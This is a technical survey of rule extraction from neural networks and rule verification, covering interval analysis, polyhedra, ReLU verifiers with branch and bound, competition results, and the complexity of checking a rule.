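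| Round | Separate ranges | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.385 |
| 4 | 0.404 | 0.384 |

The true limit is about 0.382, so linear programming gets much closer. The two methods first differ in round 2. To find the highest h₂, the simpler method combines the lowest x₁ (0.8) with the highest x₂ (0.575). But the limit on h₁ allows x₂ to reach 0.575 only when x₁ is 1. Linear programming applies this constraint while maximizing h₂, so it finds a limit of 0.050 instead of 0.084.

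Forets and Schilling report limits of 0.41 for x₂ and 0.86 for the output. The forward calculation alone gives 0.94 for the output and nothing new about x₂. (The paper prints the range of x₁ in this test as [0, 2], which is impossible for inputs between 0 and 1. The reported limits match a range of 0.8 to 1.)

This test produces no contradiction, but it still proves a rule. If x₁ is at least 0.8 and the output is at least 0.5, then x₂ is at most 0.41. So whenever x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ is above 0.41, the output is below 0.5. A failed attempt to prove a rule for a large region can thus prove it for part of that region.

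In another test, limits on both inputs conflict with an output of at least 0.5, so the intervals become empty after one round. Some rules don't need the backward phase. For example, if x₁ is at most 0.2 and x₂ is at least 0.8, the forward calculation puts the output between 0.51 and 0.79, which proves it is above 0.5.

### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used a network that models a robot arm with five joints. The network takes the joint angles and predicts the position of the arm's tip and its angle to the table on which the arm stands. Some joint positions would drive the tip into the table. Thrun wanted rules that separate these unsafe positions from the safe ones, in which the predicted height of the tip is zero or more.

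The network learned from 8,192 examples. Its features are continuous and its hidden units don't stand for separate concepts, which makes unit-by-unit extraction difficult. Thrun instead grew boxes from random joint positions that no earlier rule covered, and used VIA to check each enlargement. The rules cover both classes:

| Rules | Average coverage per rule | Coverage together | Rules per covered position |
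|---|---|---|---|
| first 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | about 3 |
| first 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | about 5 |
| first 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | about 19 |
| first 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | about 40 |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. Ten rules that each cover 9.79% would cover 97.9% if they didn't overlap, but together they cover only 30.2%, so a covered position lies in about three of them on average. Each rule starts from an uncovered position but can expand into regions that other rules already cover.

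The first rules account for most of the coverage. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rules adds only 22.8 percentage points, because the remaining positions lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where only small boxes fit. Thrun notes that this boundary is highly non-linear, so no finite number of boxes can cover the whole space.

Away from the boundary, the rules can be very general. One started from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°. A box around this position has ten limits, a lower and an upper one for each joint, and VIA allowed Thrun to remove eight of them. The result was:

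if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third joint's is at most 27.3°, then the position is safe.

This single rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions and is easy for a person to read and use. However, it has been proven only for the network, not for the arm itself. Thrun calls the network's model of the arm considerably accurate, but if the network predicts the wrong height somewhere in the region, the rule is wrong there too.

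Thrun writes that 11 rules cover an average of more than half of the space, but according to the table even 100 rules cover only 47.8%. He also writes that the network has four input units, although the arm has five joints. The ten limits in the example fit five inputs, so "four" is probably a mistake.

Thrun also mentions results on the MONK's problems, a set of artificial benchmark tasks whose correct rules are known. VIA extracted compact versions of those rules from networks with the originally published weights, which shows that the extracted rules can be short when the network has learned something simple.

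### Cost and limits

For each layer of weights, every round of VIA solves two linear programs per unit on either side, one for the unit's lower limit and one for its upper limit. A network with five inputs, five hidden units and four outputs therefore requires 38 linear programs per round, and one with 30 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and two outputs requires 256. Growing a single rule takes many such tests, and describing the robot arm's network took thousands of rules.

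Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, proved that VIA needs at most one round on a network with a single layer of weights. Linear programming finds the exact limits that the constraints allow in the first round, so a second round cannot narrow the intervals further. VIA is also complete for such a network if the features are numeric, because a single linear program contains all the constraints.

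For networks with more layers, Maire showed that the intervals converge exponentially on average, meaning that the distance to the final limits shrinks by a roughly constant factor in each round. The two-input network shows this pattern with separate ranges, where its limit on x₂ ends up near 0.404 and the distance to that value shrinks six- to eightfold per round.

Individual cases can be much slower. In the example with two identical hidden units, each round lowers the upper limit of h₁ by the output margin of 0.1. With a margin of 0.001, VIA would need 483 rounds to find the contradiction. A user who stops earlier misses some valid rules but never accepts a false one, because every intermediate set of intervals is sound.

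Thrun named speed as the first limitation. Linear programming can be slow, and searching for rules without knowledge of the problem can take a very long time. In his experiments, the intervals converged reasonably fast, and he also extracted rules from larger networks in a reasonable time. For the search, he pointed to Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method, which can use VIA as its oracle.

The form of the rules is another restriction. VIA can handle only conditions made of linear constraints, and Thrun wanted a more powerful language.

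Thrun also recognized that treating layers separately leaves some correct rules unconfirmed, as in the example with three linear hidden units. Considering several layers at once would confirm more rules, but the problem would no longer be linear. He warned that efficient non-linear methods might accept rules that don't describe the network accurately. Such a method can stop at a local minimum of the output and miss an exception to the rule, where the output is lower and belongs to another class. Linear programming avoids this problem because any minimum it finds is global.

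Thrun also doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". His results fit this view, since 10,000 rules left 15.6% of the robot arm's joint positions uncovered. However, they don't show that a compact description is impossible, because boxes fit curved boundaries poorly and VIA may have made some boxes smaller than they needed to be.

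Craven considered VIA perhaps the most general of the rule-testing methods he reviewed. It works with both numeric and yes-or-no features and requires only that the transfer functions be continuous and monotonic. He judged it weak on large problems because it lacked an efficient search and often produced rules that were narrower than necessary.

### Growing a box by gradient descent

VIA tests a box that someone else has proposed. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, let the network's own slopes determine how the box grows. Their method, interval inversion, works as follows:

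1. Choose an input and label it. This point is a box with no width.
2. Set a target range for each output unit: 0.5 to 1 for the unit of the input's class, and 0 to 0.5 for all the others.
3. Calculate the output ranges for the current box with the same forward arithmetic as in Gallant's test.
4. Measure how far the ends of these ranges are from the ends of the targets, and sum the squared differences.
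5. Move every side of the box a small step in the direction that reduces this error, and repeat from step 3.

The procedure resembles ordinary network training, except that it changes the inputs and keeps the weights fixed. It moves all sides of the box at once, so it doesn't have to test enlargements one at a time. In two-dimensional trials, a box that started as a point usually grew until it touched the class boundary.

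Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that the final box will "normally" be a valid rule. Gradient descent alone can't guarantee this, because a step may be slightly too long. But the method has already calculated the output ranges, and if they lie inside the targets, they prove the rule. Because the method uses only forward ranges, it misses the larger boxes that VIA's backward phase could confirm.

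To cover the space, the method places a grid of points over it and grows a box from each point that no earlier box contains. The experiments used four data sets with at most six inputs and ten networks for each. These are the averages for two grids, with the coverage measured on random inputs that activate exactly one output unit:

| Data set | Rules, spacing 0.2 | Coverage | Rules, spacing 0.13 | Coverage |
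|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 331 | 74.2% | 746 | 83.1% |
| Liver disorders | 6,357 | 92.6% | 19,290 | 85.1% |
| MONK 1 | 8,900 | 81.1% | 47,211 | 81.3% |
| MONK 2 | 7,288 | 93.2% | 12,943 | 83.2% |

A finer grid always produced more rules, but on two data sets coverage fell by several points, which the paper doesn't explain. For the balance data, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also added rules from 5,000 random points, which raised coverage to 95.2%, with 2,963 rules on average.

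Results for individual networks varied widely around these averages. One network for liver disorders needed only 64 rules for full coverage, and for another a single rule covered 89%. But the averages for the MONK's problems show that a list of boxes can be a very poor explanation. These problems have only 432 possible inputs, so a table of every input and its label would be more than 100 times shorter than a list of 47,211 rules. Most of the boxes must describe fractional inputs that never occur.

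The computation the grid requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.2 gives 46,656 points for six inputs and about 2 × 10²³ for 30. The number of hidden units matters much less, since it affects only the time each forward calculation takes.

The method also leaves out inputs for which two output units, or none, are above 0.5. The usual decision procedure would still assign them the class of the most active unit. In the experiments, these inputs made up as much as 8.6% of the input space for the balance data and less than 1% for the other datasets.

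### Working backwards with polyhedra

Boxes lose the relationships between units because each side limits only one unit. A polyhedron is a region bounded by any number of flat sides at any angle, so it can also express constraints such as h₃ = h₁ + h₂. *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra* (Maire, 1999) uses polyhedra to work backwards through the whole network, from the set of outputs that mean class C to the set of inputs that lead to them, called the preimage.

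Going backwards through a layer of weights is easy. If the sums y must satisfy Cy ≤ d, where C is a table of coefficients and d a list of limits, then substituting y = Wx + b gives

CWx ≤ d − Cb,

which is again a set of linear constraints, now on the activations x of the previous layer.

This substitution solves the example on which VIA failed. An exception to the rule requires h₁ + h₂ − h₃ ≤ −0.5. Replacing the hidden units with their formulas gives x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) ≤ −0.5, which simplifies to 0 ≤ −0.5. No input can satisfy this, which proves the rule on the whole square without splitting.

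Going backwards through a transfer function is harder because the function isn't a single straight line. The solution is to divide it into straight pieces and treat each one separately. A ReLU has two pieces, one for sums above 0 and one for the rest. A layer with two ReLUs therefore has four combinations of pieces, and each combination can add its own polyhedron to the preimage.

Logistic functions have no straight pieces, so the method has to approximate them. Maire states that the method can make the fidelity of the extracted rules arbitrarily high. High fidelity does not prove a rule, because a rule valid for the approximated network can have exceptions in the original. Forets and Schilling note that the approximation could be chosen so that the result errs only on the safe side, but they leave this for future work.

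For networks built from ReLUs, the calculation is exact. Forets and Schilling think that Maire's work received little attention partly because such networks were not in use at the time. They adapted the method to ReLUs and applied it to a small network trained on 100 examples of the function x²/20, with x between −20 and 20. They asked which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105. For the function itself, these inputs run from −45.83 to −44.72 and from 44.72 to 45.83. For the network, they run from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48, so the network correctly has two ranges of solutions, but they are far from the correct ones.

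Forward labelling would have been a poor way to find this out, because nobody would have known which inputs to label. Other questions don't need the backward calculation. Forets and Schilling used it to prove that the network never outputs a negative number, but this also follows from the last layer alone. Its weights are positive, its inputs come from ReLUs and so can't be negative, and its bias is 0.33, so the output is at least 0.33.

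The number of polyhedra limits the exact method. With k layers of n ReLUs each, there can be on the order of 2^(kn) polyhedra. Two layers of three units give at most 64, but two layers of 32 can give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In trials with too many units per layer to list all the combinations, most of the polyhedra were empty.

Replacing the polyhedra with boxes that contain them reduces the work. For a network with two units per layer, this made the calculation in *The inverse problem for neural networks* about 100 times faster, but the result was less precise. If the enlarged set of possible exceptions is empty, the rule is valid. VIA uses the same kind of argument.

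Another way is to follow one polyhedron at a time and go back to try another when it leads to an empty set. This finds only part of the preimage, so stopping early without finding a counterexample does not prove the rule. But if the search starts from the outputs that would contradict the rule and reaches an input in the rule's region, that input is a real counterexample, which VIA never provides.

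## Region checks with modern network verifiers

Unlike VIA, modern network verifiers can disprove a rule as well as prove it. A verifier takes a network, a region and a claim about the output, and searches the region for an input that violates the claim. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either such an input or a proof that none exists. Angluin's oracle answers subset queries in the same way.

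### Bounding and splitting

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. A verifier first calculates the range of each hidden unit's sum over the region. If the sum is never above 0, the unit is inactive and its activation is always 0. If the sum is never below 0, the unit is active and its activation equals the sum. Both cases are linear, so only the remaining units, called unstable, make the check difficult.

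Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, describe the usual treatment of unstable units, known as linear relaxation. It traps the activation between two straight lines. If the sum z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, with a slope that the verifier can choose.

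The verifier works back from the output, replacing each unstable unit with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the real output. The worst-case sum from the one-unit example is enough to find this function's lowest value over a box. If that value is above the decision threshold, the rule is valid.

If the initial bounds do not prove the property, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier bounds each case again, drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. Several verifiers also look for a counterexample before splitting, by labelling inputs and following the network's gradients towards a lower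 output.

### One split by hand

Suppose a network has one input x between −2 and 2 and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

output = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

An output above 0 means class 1, and the rule to test is that the network always outputs class 1. The sum of h₁ runs from −1 to 3 and the sum of h₂ from −2 to 2, so both units are unstable. Taking the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 2 + 0.25 = −1.75 on the output, which neither proves nor disproves the rule.

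With linear relaxation, h₁ is at least α(x + 1) and h₂ is at most (x + 2)/2. The output is therefore at least

α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/2 + 0.25 = (α − ½)x + α − 0.75.

The best choice is α = ½. The terms in x then cancel, which leaves a lower bound of −0.25. This is much closer to the truth but still not above 0, so the verifier splits on h₂:

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
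| No split | at least (x + 1)/2 | at most (x + 2)/2 | −0.25 |
| h₂ inactive, so x ≤ 0 | at least 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| h₂ active, so x ≥ 0 | x + 1 | x | 1.25 |

Both cases have a lower bound above 0, so the rule is valid. In the last row, splitting on h₂ also settled h₁, because x + 1 can't be negative when x is at least 0.

If the last constant were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the rule would be false. The bound for the inactive case would be −0.25. At x = −2, both hidden units are off and the output would be −0.25, so labelling that point would confirm the exception.

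The choice of which unit to split affects how many splits the proof needs. One option is to choose the unit with the largest gap between its upper line and the ReLU at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l). The gap is 0.75 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, so this method also selects h₂. Björklund and colleagues compared ten such measures and found the fastest progress with those based on the looseness of the relaxation.

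### What a verifier adds to VIA

VIA passes only intervals from one layer to the next, so it needed 25 boxes for the earlier example with three linear hidden units. A verifier substitutes the formulas for the hidden units into the output, as Maire's backward calculation does, and proves the example's rule on the whole square at once. For unstable units the substitution is only approximate, but it still keeps track of which inputs each unit depends on.

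Modern verifiers also add case splits. With VIA, the user can only split the input region, which soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Splitting on hidden units works better for images, according to Björklund and colleagues, while splitting on inputs can suit networks with few inputs.

A split can also replace many rounds of narrowing. VIA needed 483 rounds for two identical logistic units with an output margin of 0.001. If the two units are ReLUs, one split is enough for any margin. With the same margin of 0.001, the output is x − x + 0.001 = 0.001 when both units are active, and it is also 0.001 when both are inactive.

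The third addition is completeness. Once a case has no unstable units left, the network is linear within it, and linear programming finds its exact minimum. With n unstable units there are at most 2ⁿ such cases, so with exact arithmetic and enough time the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample. Logistic units are not piecewise linear, so splitting reduces their relaxation error but doesn't eliminate it, and the search may not end.

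Standard bound propagation has no counterpart to VIA's backward phase. Björklund and colleagues point out that a split also restricts the layers before it, which the standard method ignores. They added a backward step that narrows the ranges in those earlier layers, much as the simpler form of VIA does. In the example above, going from "h₂ is active" to "x ≥ 0" is a backward step of this kind.

### Speed and network size in 2026

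An annual competition compares verifiers on the same queries, using hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

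The winner was α,β-CROWN, which tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent and runs on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created with the coding agent Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. These are some of the winner's results:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights and biases | Time limit per query | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
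|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence safety (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Images, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images, vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
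| Images, VGGNet-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier answered every query about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries changed only a single pixel. It failed on over a third of the queries about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain several kinds of non-linear operation besides the ReLU.

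Some of the queries are rules in this report's sense. In the aircraft-parts benchmark, some have the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the predicted remaining life lies in this range". Each safeNLP query tests whether a network with 128 hidden units gives the positive class to every point in a box. The inputs are numerical summaries of sentences, and each box encloses reworded versions of one sentence. More than 60% of these rules had exceptions.

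The SafeNLP results also show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, uses the network's gradients to search for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds, but never splits. It found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418 valid rules. An extraction method that relied on such a tool would reject most of the valid rules and produce narrower ones.

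For small networks, checking many rules is now practical. α,β-CROWN solved each of the first ten ACAS Xu queries in 1.5 to 2.4 seconds, while the earliest runs on this benchmark took from seconds to days, and some never finished. A box over five inputs has ten limits, and finding each one by binary search takes about ten queries. Growing one rule would therefore take about 100 queries, or a little over three minutes at two seconds each, although queries close to the class boundary may take much longer.

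Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers penalised fourth-placed NeuralSAT for 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and the winner for one. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. However, that benchmark has almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere.

Rounding adds to the problem because different software running the same network can assign different classes to an input very close to the decision boundary. The organisers therefore rerun every counterexample in a fixed environment. A wrong "yes" is harder to detect, and Ladner and colleagues describe having verifiers output proofs along with their answers as a long-term goal.

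### Prophecy: rules about hidden units

A verifier tests rules but does not propose them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that gets its candidates from a decision tree and passes them to the verifier Marabou. Trepan's tree tests input features, whereas Prophecy's tests the activations of hidden units:

1. Run the network on a data set and record the activations in one layer, either as numbers or only as on and off.
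2. Label each input with the property of interest, such as the class that the network gives it.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label from the activations.
4. Keep every path that ends in a leaf with only one label. Each path is a rule, such as "if unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off, the network outputs class 2".
5. Measure the rules on new data.
6. For a chosen class, take the rule that covers the most training inputs and try to prove it.

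A condition on hidden units corresponds to an irregular region of the input space, so Prophecy gives Marabou a simpler one. Prophecy takes the training inputs that meet the condition and records the lowest and highest value of each input feature and of each unit in the layer. The simpler region consists of the inputs that stay within all of these ranges. For each other class, Marabou then searches the region for an input that scores higher for that class than for the rule's class. If it finds none for any class, it has proved the rule for this region, but not for inputs that meet the original condition and fall outside the ranges.

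If Marabou finds an exception or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries the remaining classes again. It first fixes the layer's activations at their values for one training input and, if that fails, fixes the input itself. Both fallbacks provide little information, because identical activations in one layer of a feed-forward network always lead to the same output, and checking a region with one input is just a membership query. Halving the ranges step by step might preserve more of the original region.

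Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by layers of 32 and 10 units. In this table, precision is the share of new images meeting the condition that have the rule's label, and recall is the share of new images with that label that meet the condition:

| The rule's label | Layer | Tests | Training images covered | Precision | Recall |
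|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly recognised 2 | 32 units | 15 | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| correctly recognised 5 | 10 units | 12 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| misclassified | 32 units | 7 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules had 100% precision on the training images, because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves.

Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds on the first attempt. However, the layer has ten units, one for each digit, so it appears to be the output layer. The condition requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine scores. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so the condition already guarantees that 5 scores higher than those eight digits. Marabou only had to prove that 5 also scores higher than 9, whose limit is 2,664.

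The rule for 2 is a better test because it concerns an earlier layer. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that no image in the region scores higher for any digit from 4 to 9 than for 2, but it had timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

### Prophecy on a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when it classifies an image correctly. CLIP had classified 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks with 98.1% accuracy. They recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each of 400 correctly classified and 97 misclassified images. Recording the activations took 262 seconds, and extracting the rules took 81 seconds. They report no proofs for this model.

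| The rule predicts that CLIP is | Precision, training | Precision, new images | Recall, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 100% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| wrong | 100% | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The figures suggest that these rules predict almost nothing, though Gopinath and colleagues see potential in them. The percentages imply 149 new images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. The first rule's condition holds for 69 of those 100 images and 34 of the 49 misclassified ones, which is 69% of each group. The other condition holds for 7 of the 100 correct images and 4 of the 49 misclassified ones. With so many activations and fewer than 350 training images, a tree can easily find tests that separate the two groups by chance.

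In a further experiment with separate labels for cars and trucks, precision on the correctly classified images was about 59%, although each of these two groups made up only a third of the new images. This is better than chance, but the rules may mostly distinguish cars from trucks.

### Dropping features while a verifier checks

Even a proven rule about hidden units is hard for a person to use, because checking whether an input meets its condition requires running the network. Prophecy can translate such a rule into one about input features. It starts from one input and removes features one at a time, as long as Marabou confirms that the remaining features still guarantee the hidden-unit condition.

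This is the condition-dropping loop with a verifier as its oracle, so the result again depends on the order in which the tool tries the features. When applied directly to the predicted class, the loop produces an abductive or minimal explanation, a set of feature values from which no feature can be removed. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) is an early example, and VeriX is a later one.

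Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, compared such explanations with two alternatives, on a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features with 50 hidden units. Interval explanations start from a minimal explanation and widen its fixed values into ranges. Space explanations, their own method, can combine several features in one inequality. These are the averages per patient:

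| Explanation | Features freed or widened | Conditions | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Space | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The minimal explanations needed one call per feature, as expected from the loop. This takes little computation for 13 features but a lot for images. Labbaf and colleagues ran VeriX on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, using digit images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. VeriX makes one query per pixel, so the number of queries rose from 100 to 2,500 over this range, and the running time rose steeply.

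### Reading a region off a proof

Space explanations avoid the repeated queries by deriving a rule from a solver's proof. For an input with class C, the solver proves that the network cannot assign it any other class, and the proof shows which facts about the input were necessary. Craig interpolation turns this proof into a condition that the original input meets and that guarantees class C for every input that meets it. The condition mentions only input features, so it can be used as the condition of a valid rule.

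Suppose a network outputs class 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the starting input is x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8. An exception would need x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, but the input's values sum to 1.7. This contradiction depends only on the sum, so "x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.7" is a valid condition. The negation of the exception's requirement, "x₁ + x₂ > 1", is also valid and covers the whole class, including the gaps that boxes left along the diagonal in the earlier example.

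Interpolation algorithms differ in how far they move from the input towards the boundary. In the experiments by Labbaf and colleagues, the most conservative algorithm returned only the original input. The results in the table above come from an algorithm that produces large regions.

These regions are harder to read. The explanation for a heart patient has 51 inequalities on average, and each can involve several features. Removing every inequality the proof doesn't need shortens the explanation and enlarges the region. For one of the algorithms, this left only 3.8 inequalities, but the time per patient rose from 0.04 to about 17 seconds. On a network with 15 input features and three small hidden layers, the same reduction exceeded the two-hour limit for 50 samples.

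Without the reduction, computing an explanation for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units took about ten seconds. Adding layers slowed the method more than it slowed VeriX. Labbaf and colleagues think this is probably because their general-purpose solver has no shortcuts for neural networks.

### Computing where a class lies

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a class, whereas the methods so far start from a rule or an input. It approximates the class's preimage, the set of inputs that the network puts in that class. In the paper's running example, a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs assigns positions in a square to four parking lots. A verifier can check whether every position in one quarter of the square gets lot 1. PREMAP describes which positions get lot 1, which is more useful when some positions in that quarter do not.

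PREMAP uses the same bounds and splits as a verifier, but it keeps the lower bound as a function of the input instead of reducing it to its lowest value. Wherever this function is above 0, the class is certain. In the false version of the worked example, the output is h₁ − h₂ − 0.25. With α = 1, the bound before splitting is x/2 − 0.25, which proves class 1 for x above 0.5. After the split on h₂, the bound is 0.75 for x ≥ 0 and x + 0.75 for x ≤ 0. These two bounds prove class 1 for every x above −0.75, which is exactly where the network outputs class 1.

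In general, the result is a list of non-overlapping polyhedra, each of which is a valid rule with oblique conditions. PREMAP can also use upper bounds to enclose the class from outside, and every input outside that enclosure gets some other class.

The method labels random inputs to estimate how much of the class each part of the region still misses, and uses these estimates to decide where to split next. It therefore uses both kinds of question, proving the rules with bounds and estimating their coverage with membership queries. Björklund and colleagues found that 2,000 samples gave a confidence interval for coverage less than one percentage point wide in most of their tasks.

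PREMAP2 was at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks with few inputs. On image classifiers, including one with three convolutional layers, the task was to find which colourings of a small patch leave the predicted class unchanged. With a limit of ten minutes per image on one graphics processor, PREMAP2 finished about three times as many of the non-trivial cases as PREMAP.

### How large the proved regions are

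A proof about a tiny region is a weak rule, however large the network. The vision transformer queries let each of 3,072 pixel values change by at most 1/255 of its full range, so each query covers about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images. Another benchmark, on indoor scenes, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. These proofs show that the network's answer is stable near one picture, but they give little information about what distinguishes one class from another.

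Minimal explanations can be just as narrow. In the heart network, about eight of the 13 features keep their exact values, so the rule might apply only to patients with a cholesterol level of exactly 233. If any fixed feature is continuous, the region has no volume. Interval explanations still leave between two and three features fixed on average. Space explanations relax all of them, but when Labbaf and colleagues compared the two types for the same patient, each covered some inputs that the other missed. Applying interpolation to an interval explanation gave a strictly larger region and took 2.5 seconds per patient.

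By default, PREMAP2 stops once its rules cover 90% of the class within the chosen region. But that region can be small. For example, when only a 6 × 6 pixel patch can vary, 108 of the image's 3,072 values can change freely and the rest stay fixed, so the rules describe variations of a single image.

Prophecy's regions are much larger when measured by the data they cover instead of by volume. Its proven rule for the digit 5 covers 81% of the training images that the network correctly recognises as a 5. However, the rule's condition is on the network's own units, and in this case it comes close to restating the prediction.

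The largest human-readable regions still come from networks with few inputs. Thrun's rule for the robot arm used two limits to cover 17.1% of all joint positions. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, tools check whether safety conditions for control systems hold everywhere in a bounded state space. The networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools answered all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

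## How hard a region check is, and how many queries are needed

The computation needed to extract rules depends on how many queries a method makes and how much work each one takes. A membership query takes one pass through the network. For the network with 1,554 weights and biases from the first section, that is about 1,500 multiplications for any input. The work for a subset query varies widely. One check may end after a single bound calculation, while another on a network of the same size may never finish in practice.

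### Why checking a rule is co-NP-complete

Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule is valid for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The term combines two facts:

- **The problem is in co-NP.** Whenever the answer is no, some short piece of evidence shows it, and a computer can check that evidence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the evidence is an exception to the rule.
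- **It is as hard as any problem in co-NP.** A computer can quickly translate every other problem in that class into a rule check. A method that was fast on all rule checks would therefore be fast on all of them, which would prove that P = NP. Nobody has settled that question, but most researchers expect the answer to be no.

Papers on verifiers usually describe the search for an exception rather than the check for validity. That search is NP-complete. It is in NP because a yes answer has short evidence, namely the exception itself.

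The proof of hardness translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For a puzzle with q clauses, Wurm's network works as follows:

1. Each variable xᵢ becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two hidden values represent "xᵢ" and "not xᵢ": f(2xᵢ − 1) and f(1 − 2xᵢ). The function f, which takes three ReLUs, replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. At most one of the two values is above 0.
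2. For each clause, the network adds the values of its three parts and applies f again.
3. The output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)), which reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". With the two clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", some of the outputs are:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
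|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row solves the puzzle and is an exception to the rule. If a puzzle has no solution, rounding each value of an input to 0 or 1 always gives values that fail at least one clause. All three parts of that clause are also 0 for the original input. The other clauses add up to at most q − 1, so the output is 0 for every input and the rule is valid.

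A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 1,801 ReLUs, which is small by current standards, but the variables can be set in about 10³⁰ ways. The rule is very simple, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network.

Confirming an exception is comparatively easy. With yes-or-no features, one label is enough. With numeric features, writing down an exact exception might take many digits, so Wurm instead uses a list of which ReLUs are active and which side of each boundary in the rule the input and output lie on. Once these are fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether such an input exists. Finding the right list is hard because there can be up to 2¹⁸⁰¹ patterns.

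Some valid rules probably have no short evidence of this kind. If they all did, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most researchers also doubt. If a verifier outputs proofs with its answers, as the competition's organisers would like, some of those proofs may therefore have to be extremely long.

The result also implies that, unless P = NP, any check that always finishes in polynomial time and never accepts a false rule must fail to confirm some valid rules. Validity interval analysis (VIA) with a fixed number of rounds is such a check. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of valid rules it misses, but not to zero while it still runs in polynomial time and accepts no false rules.

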